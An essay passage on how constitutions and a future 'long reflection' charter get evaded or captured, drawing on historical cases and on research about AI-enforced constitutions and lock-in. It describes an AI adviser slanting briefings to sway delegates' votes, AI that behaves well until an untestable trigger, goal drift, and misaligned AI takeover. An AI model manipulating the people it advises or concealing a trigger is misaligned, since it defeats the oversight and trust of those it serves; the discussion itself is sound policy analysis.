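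This kind of evasion is old. In 431 BC the Athenians set aside 1,000 talents of silver for use only if an enemy fleet attacked the city, and made it a capital crime to propose spending the money on anything else. Thucydides records that after Chios, an important ally, revolted in 412, they cancelled the penalty and voted to spend the money on ships. Portugal's 1976 constitution called recent nationalisations irreversible and listed collective ownership of the main means of production among its unamendable principles. In 1989 parliament amended the list and removed both protections.

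*The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* describes a similar gap in Israel. Overriding one protected article directly takes two thirds of parliament, but a simple majority can avoid that requirement by amending the next article. South Africa's drafters avoided this mistake by making the subsection that requires 75% apply to itself as well as to the founding values.

Even a protection that people can remove in two steps may be worth having. A commenter on I-CONnect, a blog about constitutional law, argues that the first step makes politicians vote openly on whether to remove the protection, gives voters time to react, and may lose the politicians some support. The political theorist Andrew Arato replies that politicians could put both steps in one package and pass it on successive days. He is right if the charter permits this, but a charter could require ten years between the votes, so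 that different delegates would take the second step.

### Hungary's four-fifths rule

Hungary's constitution was easy to amend. Kovács and Tóth (2011), in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation*, explain that an amendment needed two thirds of parliament, or 258 of its 386 members, with no referendum or second vote. In the mid-1990s, a governing coalition with two thirds of the seats restrained itself by adding Article 24(5), which required four fifths of all members to approve the detailed rules for preparing a new constitution. Talks on a new constitution collapsed in 1997, and the old one stayed in force.

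In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democratic partner won 53% of the vote and 263 seats, five more than they needed to amend the constitution but 46 short of four fifths. On 5 July parliament repealed Article 24(5) by a two-thirds majority. The governing parties then wrote a new constitution. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele (2013) told a US commission that parliament had one month to debate it and that only the governing bloc voted for it.

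Arato (2011) argues in *Arato on Constitution Making in Hungary and the 4/5 Rule* that the repeal was invalid. Article 24(5) didn't mention itself, but he thinks it must have covered itself implicitly. Otherwise parliament could have avoided the four-fifths requirement for making the rules whenever it preferred to use two thirds, and the article would have been pointless. He says people have always read the German unamendable clause this way, though some scholars classify it as not protecting itself.

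It's also unclear whether the four-fifths rule was still in force. Arato reports that the parliament that adopted it intended it to expire, but mistakenly put the expiry date only in the accompanying legislation. That legislation lapsed, while Article 24(5) stayed in the constitution. Judging by the drafters' intent, one could conclude that the rule had already expired and Fidesz was only removing obsolete text. Arato goes by the text, which was still in the constitution, and adds that Fidesz thought it necessary to repeal the article instead of ignoring it. This last point is weak, since a careful lawyer might repeal a clause that had probably expired to remove any doubt.

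*The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* (2018) concludes that the new constitution was revolutionary in content but mostly not in procedure, though it lists the four-fifths rule as a complication. No court settled the matter. Arato thought the main obstacle to a challenge was the Constitutional Court's declaration that it could not review constitutional amendments. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), in July 2011, three months after parliament adopted the new constitution, the court left open whether it could review how an amendment had passed, but still denied that it could judge the content. An amendment in March 2013 expressly prohibited the court from judging content.

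Even a rule without loopholes might not have changed much. A four-fifths majority required 309 of the 386 seats, and Orbán's bloc could have reached 310 with the 47 votes of the far-right party Jobbik, without any from the Socialists or the liberal opposition. The rule also covered only the preparations for a new constitution, so he could have rewritten most of the old one by amendment.

The larger weakness was the electoral system, which turned 53% of the votes into 68% of the seats. Scheppele blames the combination of this system and an easy amendment rule. Fidesz later protected many of its own laws with a two-thirds requirement, but this protected them only as long as the opposition didn't win two thirds of the seats. In April 2026, Péter Magyar's TISZA party won 141 of 199 seats, also with 53% of the vote, as Uitz reports in *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*. A threshold of 90 delegates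 would likewise offer a long reflection little protection if half the population could choose that many. A long reflection would need to worry about this more than a country does, because it would have to invent a way of choosing delegates from the whole world.

### Judges who add limits and judges who remove them

India's constitution contains no unamendable clauses, but its judges have made parts of it unamendable. In the 1960s and early 1970s, parliament and the Supreme Court fought over land reform, and parliament amended the constitution to stop the judges from striking down its laws. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged limits on how much land the monastery could own. In April 1973 the court upheld most of the amendments, but ruled by seven votes to six that parliament couldn't amend the constitution in ways that altered its "basic structure". The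 seven judges didn't agree on a full list of what that included.

Two years later, another court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament. Parliament amended the constitution to put the dispute beyond judicial review, and the Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment. In 1976 parliament passed an amendment declaring that its power to amend had no limits. The Supreme Court struck that down too, in 1980, which prevented parliament from using the amendment rule to remove the protection.

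Article 239 of Honduras's 1982 constitution banned anyone who had been president from holding the office again, and removed from public office anyone who proposed changing this. Article 374 prohibited amendments to the re-election ban and to Article 374 itself. In April 2015 the five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber unanimously set Article 239 aside. They held that it violated rights to free expression and political participation that the constitution and human rights treaties protect. The president, Juan Orlando Hernández, stood again in 2017 and won a disputed election.

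The judges had a reasonable argument about free expression. It's hard to defend a rule that punishes people for proposing to change it, and a long reflection should not have one. But the judges could have struck down the punishment and kept the term limit. Their independence was also in doubt, because in December 2012 Congress, which Hernández then led, had dismissed and replaced four of the chamber's five judges.

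Both courts claimed the power to decide which parts of a constitution could override others. India's judges used it to restrain a powerful government, while Honduras's judges used it to free one from a restraint, even though the Honduran text was far more explicit. Landau (2013) argues in *Abusive Constitutionalism* that such legal defences are often hard to use against would-be authoritarians or easy for them to avoid. India is a partial counterexample, but its court ruled by a majority of one, and the government responded by passing over three senior judges to appoint a chief justice who had sided with it.

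This evidence applies well to a long reflection, because its judges could permit a launch without an assembly vote by ruling that the launch is reversible. The charter therefore has to protect how judges are appointed at least as strongly as it protects the ban they interpret. Even then, a patient faction would have many chances to choose the judges over centuries of appointments.

Founders who distrust both judges and politicians might try to rely on neither. Oren Perez, in Verfassungsblog's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022), points out that a mayor who installs speed bumps makes a policy harder to reverse than one who lowers the speed limit. Software that carries out its instructions automatically can bind people even more tightly. A reflection could use both, for example by having automated spacecraft destroy any probe that left the solar system. That might hold much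 better than a clause, but a mistake would also be much harder to correct. Perez wants such commitments to include a release mechanism and to go through stricter deliberation before adoption. The release would need rules about who may use it and with how many votes, which brings back most of the difficulties of an entrenched clause.

### Binding people who never agreed

A clause that does hold raises a different objection, that the founders have no right to decide for people who come later. Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years. He rejected the reply that the living can always repeal what they dislike, because factions take over public councils, bribery corrupts them, and the people can't easily assemble. Madison answered that if nobody revokes a law, the living have tacitly consented to it. He also feared that regular expiry would produce harmful factions and periods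 without a government.

Jörg Tremmel, a political theorist writing in the Intergenerational Justice Review, explains why tacit consent fails for entrenched clauses. He imagines a constitution that takes 75% of the vote to amend, in which 51% to 74% of citizens have opposed one clause for fifty years. The clause survives, but nobody could say that people have accepted it. In the example assembly, a clause that takes 90 votes to change could likewise survive the opposition of 89 delegates. Tremmel also rejects the reply that later generations can always revolt, because revolutions usually kill many people.

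Melissa Schwartzberg argues in *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007) that people who entrench a law treat their own judgement as more reliable than that of everyone who comes after them, and that if they are wrong, they have made their mistake harder to correct. She also argues that entrenched laws still change, because entrenchment moves the power to change them from legislatures to courts, as happened in Honduras. Her argument about error is especially strong for a long reflection, which assumes that people today make serious moral errors they can't yet see.

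Defenders of entrenchment often compare it to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The political theorist Jon Elster developed the comparison in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), a study of people who restrict their own choices because they expect to choose badly later. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he largely withdrew the comparison for constitutions because founders mostly bind other people. He still thought that delays and supermajorities could protect a society from decisions made in anger or panic.

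The legal scholar Stephen Holmes gave a different reply in 1988, comparing constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which restrict speakers but also let them communicate. People who inherit a working procedure can debate slavery or taxation without first having to agree on how to debate. This is a good defence of entrenching voting rights and free inquiry. It is a weaker defence of entrenching the ban on irreversible acts, because that ban rules out some of the things people might decide to do.

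The comparison with Ulysses is also imperfect because he knew in advance that the song was a trap. The founders of a long reflection don't know whether a later wish to lift the ban would come from temptation or from better understanding, and the delegates who felt it wouldn't know either. But the founders do know that wrongly lifting the ban, unlike wrongly keeping it, can't be undone. This is a reason to make the delegates wait and vote again, perhaps after consulting people who haven't been exposed to the same influence, but not to bind them permanently.

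If the founders and most other people lived for 1,000 years, they would mainly be binding themselves, and Jefferson's complaint about the dead would lose much of its force. Schwartzberg's objection would still apply, because people could remain mistaken throughout such long lives.

Tremmel proposes that a commission review the constitution clause by clause every 25 years or so and recommend changes. According to the editorial in the same journal issue, the contributors all oppose permanent unamendability, though a temporary bar may be justified while support for a new constitution is still growing. A charter could combine the two ideas by making the ban unamendable for its first 25 years and then letting 75 delegates change it after a commission's review. Because the ban would stay in force when the 25 years ended, nobody would gain by having ships ready on that date.

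## How could these rules lock in an outcome or be captured?

A faction could obey every clause of such a charter and still end up in permanent control. It could renew mandates when they fell due, admit new members by the proper vote and fill vacancies on the court. Each period in power could make the next one easier to secure, so the faction wouldn't have to secure permanent control all at once.

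Leaders could stay in power indefinitely without ever having a way to rule forever, as long as they keep getting better at staying in power. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. In his example, leaders use ten years in power to secure 20 more, and then use those to secure 40.

If a faction has a 20% chance of losing power each term, it is certain to lose power eventually. If it halves that risk after each term, its chance of never losing power is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 65%.

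| Risk of losing power in each term | Survives 10 terms | Survives 1,000 terms | Never loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%… | 11% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5%… | 54% | 22% | 0% |
| 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5%… | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the middle row, the risk in each term is 20% divided by the term's number. It falls slowly enough that the risks have an infinite sum, so the faction still loses eventually, but this could take a very long time. If the terms double in length, as in MacAskill's example, the first ten last 10,230 years.

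Resistance works best early. If opponents double the risk of losing power in the first term of the bottom row, from 20% to 40%, the chance of permanent rule falls from 65% to 49%. If they double the risk in the fifth term, from 1.25% to 2.5%, the chance falls only to 64%. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to rule indefinitely.

An outcome could be locked in without anyone planning it. MacAskill notes in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that a group might at first just want to stay in office, and only later start fixing particular laws or values. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) describe a similar process that a long reflection could also follow, in which people first make themselves safe, then become steadily less likely to change course as they grow more confident in their values. Society would also become more stable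 if a small group did the same, so stability alone is a poor test of whether the rules have been captured. A better test is whether opponents of the people in charge could still win a vote.

### Extending a mandate

A sunset clause is meant to interrupt this process by requiring the people in power to seek renewal of their powers. It fails if by then they control the people who decide whether to grant it.

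Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, the elected parliament. Under Article 5, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act*, it would lapse on 1 April 1937, or earlier if a different cabinet took over. Article 2, quoted in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*, barred the cabinet's laws from affecting the institutions of the Reichstag or the Reichsrat, which represented the German states. It also preserved the president's rights.

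Morsey (2010), in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, explains how the government got the two-thirds majority it needed to pass the Enabling Act. It excluded all 81 Communist deputies, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were under arrest or had fled. The governing parties also changed the rules so that absent deputies could count towards the quorum, though they did not end up needing the change. Hitler won over the Catholic Centre Party with promises. The 94 Social Democrats who attended voted against the act.

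Most of the safeguards were gone within 18 months. In January 1934 the Reichstag, by then entirely Nazi, gave the cabinet power to make new constitutional law. The cabinet abolished the Reichsrat in February, and Hitler took over the president's powers in August.

The regime respected the expiry date for longer, since it gave up almost nothing by doing so. The Reichstag unanimously extended the Act in January 1937, and in January 1939 extended it again, to 10 May 1943. Officials prepared another extension for January 1943, but Hitler decided that the Reichstag would not meet. In March one official suggested letting the Act expire, because the public took the cabinet's lawmaking for granted and only a few lawyers remembered what it was based on. Instead, Hitler issued a decree on 10 May telling the cabinet to keep making laws, and reserved the option of asking the Reichstag to confirm this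 later. The Reichstag never confirmed it, and the regime fell two years afterwards. By the count that Morsey reprints, the cabinet made 986 laws after the Act passed and the Reichstag made seven, two of which were the extensions.

A shorter limit probably wouldn't have helped. In a 1946 letter, the former chancellor Heinrich Brüning claimed that he and the leader of Hitler's coalition partner had privately agreed to propose a limit of six months. Brüning had voted for the Act and had reasons to make his part look better. Even if his claim is true, every party except Hitler's had disappeared by mid-July 1933, less than four months after the vote and before a six-month limit would have expired.

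The clearest early sign came before the first vote, when the government excluded elected deputies. Another early sign is an exception made for one person. El Salvador's 1939 constitution banned consecutive presidential terms but let the legislature extend the term of the dictator Maximiliano Hernández Martínez "on this one occasion only" (Olmedo 2025, *From Term Limits to No Limits*). In 1944 he amended the constitution to get another extension.

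A long reflection could give renewal votes to people whom the delegates can't choose or dismiss, such as a jury drawn by lot from the public. The jurors would know less than the delegates and might end a useful reflection by mistake. No renewal rule could protect them from someone willing to arrest them.

### Changing who votes

A faction that lacks the votes can try to create more voters. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) considers a group of democracies that jointly develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can, and becomes so powerful that it in effect governs the world. If each citizen had an equal vote, the country whose population grew fastest could take control. A country might increase its population by creating digital citizens, or by using artificial wombs and having robots raise the children.

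Digital people could capture a vote very quickly by copying themselves. Suppose that ten billion people each have one vote and one digital person starts making copies that can also vote. If their number doubles every day, they will have more than two thirds of the votes after 35 days. A group that starts with 1% of the population needs only eight doublings to pass two thirds.

The members' voting records might reveal what was happening. Two people who voted independently on 20 evenly balanced questions would agree on all of them about once in a million (2⁻²⁰), so a large group of new members who always agreed would be suspicious. But members of a church or a party may also vote alike for honest reasons, so agreement alone can't be enough to disqualify anyone.

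MacAskill and Hadshar would give each country a fixed share of the votes, based roughly on its size at the start. They acknowledge that the shares could become very unfair. If two countries begin with ten million people and ten votes each, and one grows to a billion, each of its citizens will have a hundredth of the influence of a citizen of the other. This is one reason they want the arrangement to be temporary.

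With fixed shares, factions within a country could also compete to outgrow each other. A commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, points out that the fastest-growing faction could take over the country's share, and that people often agree more with some foreigners than with their political opponents at home. The same faction might therefore take over several countries' shares.

Another option is for all the copies of a person to share one vote. Nobody would then gain votes by copying themselves, but the rule would be hard to defend after a few centuries. By then a thousand copies of one person might have lived very different lives, and each would still have only a thousandth of a vote.

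### Controlling the agenda and the advice

A presiding officer can sometimes decide the result by choosing the order in which options are compared, without changing anyone's vote. In the voting cycle described earlier, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose the assembly compares two options and then puts the winner against the third. An officer who wants A can begin with B against C, because B wins and then loses to A. If the officer begins with C against A, the final winner is B, and if the officer begins with A against B, the final winner is C.

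Advisers can have just as much influence. Suppose lifting the ban on irreversible acts takes 67 votes, and each delegate has an independent 50% chance of voting yes. The motion then has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of passing. If all the delegates use the same AI adviser, and slanted briefings raise each one's chance of voting yes to 60%, the motion's chance rises to about 9%. No delegate would notice much, since on average 40% of the assembly would still vote no.

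If the delegates used five separate advisers, with 20 delegates each, and only one adviser was slanted, the chance would be about 1 in 600, which is still higher than it should be but far below 9%. The benefit depends on the advisers really being separate, because five products built on the same underlying model might share the same slant.

Warning signs would include one company supplying most of the advice, proposals that never reach a vote, and sudden haste. Hungary's parliament, for instance, had only a month to debate a whole constitution. A charter could set a minimum time for debate, choose the order of votes by lot and let any 20 delegates add an alternative to the agenda. But the minimum time would delay decisions in an emergency, and 20 delegates could flood the agenda with alternatives. If majority preferences formed a cycle, so that every option lost to some other option, drawing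 lots would only replace a manipulated result with an arbitrary one.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest a more thorough check for AI judges, in which an institution makes many copies of the same judge and gives each the evidence in a different order, with a different summary. If the verdicts differ, something other than the evidence is probably affecting them. An assembly could run the same check with separate groups of people, as suggested earlier for changes to its standards, but it might learn only that the answer is unreliable.

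### Appointing the interpreters

El Salvador's 1983 constitution was unusually strict about presidents staying in office, and Olmedo lists six provisions against it. One stripped citizenship rights from anyone who promoted re-election, and another said breaking the rule "compels insurrection". Article 248 made the rules on alternation in the presidency unamendable and required two successive legislatures to approve any other amendment.

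On 1 May 2021 El Salvador's legislature, controlled by allies of President Nayib Bukele, dismissed all the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. It appointed replacements the same day without following the constitution's selection procedure. Four months later, the new judges ruled that a sitting president could stand for a second term in a row. They reasoned that the constitution's ban on immediate re-election applied only to the previous president. Bukele won the next election and began his second term in June 2024.

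In April 2024 El Salvador's outgoing legislature voted to let a single legislature amend the constitution, and the new legislature ratified the change in January 2025. Both votes followed the old procedure. The new Article 248 still barred amendments to the rules on alternation. Amnesty International's *El Salvador* (2025) says the organisation had warned about the process in May 2024 and February 2025.

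On 31 July 2025 the legislature used the shorter procedure to allow indefinite re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six and abolish run-off elections, by a vote of 57 to 3. EFE's *El Salvador Approves Indefinite Presidential Re-Election, Backed by Bukele-Controlled Legislature* (2025) reports that the legislature waived its normal procedure and didn't study the proposal first. Approval and ratification together took three hours and 47 minutes. According to El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025), the ruling party's leader in the legislature justified ratifying so soon by producing certificates from the official gazette. International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025) explains that the package also cut Bukele's current term to three years so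 that the new rules could apply from 2027.

The legislature had therefore amended rules that Article 248 still protected. Olmedo thinks there is no remedy within the country, because it has no independent constitutional court. The amendment passed with 57 of 60 votes, or 95%, so a higher threshold wouldn't have helped.

The ruling party said the changes would reduce election costs and bring stability. Bukele might also have won a third term under any rules. In a survey that Olmedo cites, 67.3% of Salvadorans said they had some or a lot of confidence in him, but 57.9% thought people were somewhat or very likely to suffer consequences for criticising him or the government, so the first figure is hard to interpret. The procedure is stronger evidence of capture than the survey. The legislature first replaced the officials who judged whether the rules were followed, and every later step depended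 on the new officials not objecting.

A charter could stagger the judges' appointments. If nine judges served single 18-year terms, with one seat opening every two years, a faction would need at least eight years to appoint a majority. This delay would be useful, although the leaders in MacAskill's example could still appoint a majority within their first ten years. It would not help if the faction could dismiss all nine judges at once, so the charter would also have to invalidate rulings by improperly appointed judges and keep the ban in force until a proper court sat. However, the assembly would need just as long to replace a bad court lawfully.

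### Changing what delegates want

People who grow up under a regime may come to approve of it, as Hanson fears they would in a long reflection. MacAskill thinks technology could make such approval much more reliable. In the Forethought essay, he argues that most future minds will probably be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents might be able to choose their children's preferences too. A future dictator might not need to spy on anyone, because the citizens would sincerely support the regime.

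People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer could choose to become certain of a doctrine whatever the evidence, or a party member could make their loyalty irrevocable to prove it to other members. If enough people did this under social pressure, society could become locked into its values without a dictator.

MacAskill also mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones take their place. Moral progress may depend on newcomers in the same way. If so, a well-meaning society that designed its children to share its morals would lose one of its main ways of finding errors.

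This kind of capture is hard to detect because it looks like learning. Suppose support for a policy rises from 60% to 95% over two centuries. The assembly could present the same arguments to communities that had lived apart from it. If only 60% of people there found them convincing, the arguments alone would not explain the rise. To keep this test possible, the charter could guarantee some communities their own schools, advisers and seats in the assembly, but some of those communities might then teach their children things everyone else considered cruel or false.

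Another possible check is to consult a mind from before the change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the original version of an AI judge and showing it an accurate summary of what a later version has decided. If the original is confident that the later version has broken a rule it never wanted broken, the institution can treat this as a sign of drift. But an American founder brought back from 1789 might also be confident that giving women the vote had broken such a rule. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can also block changes that come from reflection, and they hope most institutions would welcome those changes.

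### A constitution that AI enforces

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could make it technically possible to preserve and enforce almost any constitution for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that anyone will do this. Their argument assumes that AI can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and that a large majority of the world's military and economic powers agree to set up an institution to enforce the constitution.

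The institution would first have to preserve what its founders meant. Later readers of a written text would have to guess how it applies to new cases. The founders could instead store an AI that had discussed many hard cases with them or, if people learn to emulate brains, copies of their own minds. Storing several digital copies makes errors very rare. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. With 21 copies, the chance is about 3 in 10¹⁷.

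The institution would also have to act on that meaning. AI officials might not have ambitions of their own, as human officials do, and AI police and soldiers could do the work that now depends on human loyalty. Since experience might gradually change an AI's goals, the institution could frequently reset its officials to an earlier, tested version. It could also have less experienced copies supervise them, take a majority vote among several copies, and consult the original on hard questions.

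Finally, it would have to survive. It could keep spare copies all over the Earth, with energy supplies that would work even if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sun. It could also watch its opponents. In 2022, hardware with perhaps as much computing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall a lot. They think a rich future society could afford an AI to watch each person, though much less surveillance would probably be enough.

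MacAskill's 2025 version reduces this to a few steps. A dominant country, company or alliance trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. It then gives the AGI control of the police and armed forces, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the constitution's meaning is unclear. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check that the working versions haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

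He adds that a country could do this within its own borders without dominating the world. Two rivals could also use AI to enforce a treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would comply with it. Finnveden and colleagues see this as a possible solution to the old problem that countries often can't trust each other to keep a bargain once the balance of power shifts.

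### The exits it would close

People have usually escaped bad constitutions in ways the constitutions didn't provide for, such as reinterpreting them. Suppose the founders of a long reflection believe that tripling the human lifespan is irreversible, and their descendants disagree. Human judges could quietly adopt the newer view, but an AI that consulted a stored copy of the founders' minds would keep giving the founders' answer.

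Another way to escape a locked-in rule is to disobey it. The American states did so when they replaced the Articles of Confederation without the unanimous consent that the Articles required. An AI enforcer loyal to the Articles would have had to stop them. Human officials sometimes ignore violations, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders to shoot, but such an AI would have no reason to do either.

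A regime that can't be changed in any other way can still collapse. Hitler's ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war, and Hernández Martínez's fell the same year he arranged his second extension. An enforcer with backup copies and no serious rivals would probably avoid both fates. It also wouldn't die, though it's unclear how much death has limited past regimes. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in communist Russia and China. They also cite a then unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who estimates that the average dictator would have ruled for only about four more years without ageing. Sandberg's estimate suggests that replacing disloyal soldiers and officials would matter more than making the ruler immortal.

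With these exits closed, a drafting error could last as long as the enforcer. National constitutions have a yearly replacement risk of 3.6%, as estimated earlier, so a mistake in one lasts about 28 years on average if nobody amends it first. If the enforcer reduced that risk to one in a million per year, the average would be a million years. All 21 copies of the text would preserve the mistake, because error correction only protects against changes made after the founders finish writing.

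An error can also make the charter too weak. In the example assembly, 67 delegates could remove the ban in two steps even if changing it directly took 90 votes. A faithful enforcer would allow this, because the charter does. If the same 67 then passed a clause making themselves permanent rulers, the enforcer would defend that clause too. The enforcer would make every route to capture more dangerous, because it would protect whoever had last amended the charter lawfully.

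Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that stays fixed except for a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It could then be changed only by lawful means, so if a faction gained control of the voters or their advisers, nobody could rely on civil disobedience or revolution to correct the result.

### The case for an enforcer of the ban

The ban on irreversible acts is still unusually well suited to AI enforcement, because a single breach could defeat its purpose. If human enforcers had a 0.05% chance each year of failing to stop a launch, the ban would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 years without a breach. If an AI enforcer made such failures a hundred times rarer, the chance would be about 95%.

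The enforcer's job could also be fairly narrow. Finnveden and colleagues think that even a regime concerned with its own survival might only have to prevent weapons capable of enormous destruction and unauthorised journeys into space. A long reflection would have reason to stop both anyway. An enforcer that did nothing else wouldn't have to control what people said, how they lived or whom they elected.

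It would be safer still to give the enforcer a list of forbidden acts, such as sending a probe out of the solar system, than to ask it to decide what counts as irreversible. The assembly could vote to shorten the list or switch the enforcer off, and the change would take effect if people the delegates hadn't chosen confirmed it some years later. If the list was too long, people would lose time and opportunities until they changed it, but an omission could let somebody do something irreversible.

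Even a narrow enforcer would be dangerous. To stop every launch, it would have to be stronger than anyone who might attempt one, so whoever learned to change its instructions could use it to rule. It might also block an emergency response the founders hadn't foreseen, such as an interceptor to catch probes that had already escaped. These are strong reasons to separate control of the off switch from control of the enforcer's list of tasks, and to make adding a task much harder than removing one.

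### Doubts about feasibility

Researchers don't yet know how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, which is called the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think enforcement would require solving only a relatively easy version of it, because human-level AI would be enough and an institution without rivals could spend as much time and money as it liked on testing. But the first developers of AGI might be short of time and under pressure from competitors. If they failed to align their AI, the likely result would be rule by AI with goals that nobody chose.

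Keeping an AI's goals stable for millions of years is harder to guarantee than giving it the right ones at the start. Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing information and surviving threats solid, but they are less sure that an AI's goals would stay the same. An AI has to keep learning to be useful, and what it learns could change its values if they aren't cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking. Tests could miss a problem, because an AI might behave well until it saw something its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Inspecting its internal workings could help if people or other AIs can understand them.

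A single dominant institution might also never emerge. A reader of MacAskill's summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asks what would happen if several immortal AI institutions with conflicting values fought one another. Natural selection might then keep changing which values survived. MacAskill's partial answer, in his longer essay, is that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so each power could keep its territory indefinitely. But he notes that past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary.

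MacAskill says he isn't confident that any of this will happen, but he expects events this century to remove about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Finnveden and colleagues think a society that lasts a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, leaving aside encounters with aliens. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society could last that long by standing still.

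Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution very afraid of drift could stop its AIs from considering troublesome arguments, or halt progress in philosophy altogether. They also allow that institutions that kept doing philosophy might all come to behave similarly, in which case only those that refused to inquire could stay locked into different values. A long reflection can't avoid inquiry in these ways, so its enforcer would have to stay committed to the ban while delegates debated whether the ban was right, and understand their arguments well enough to recognise a genuine decision to lift it.
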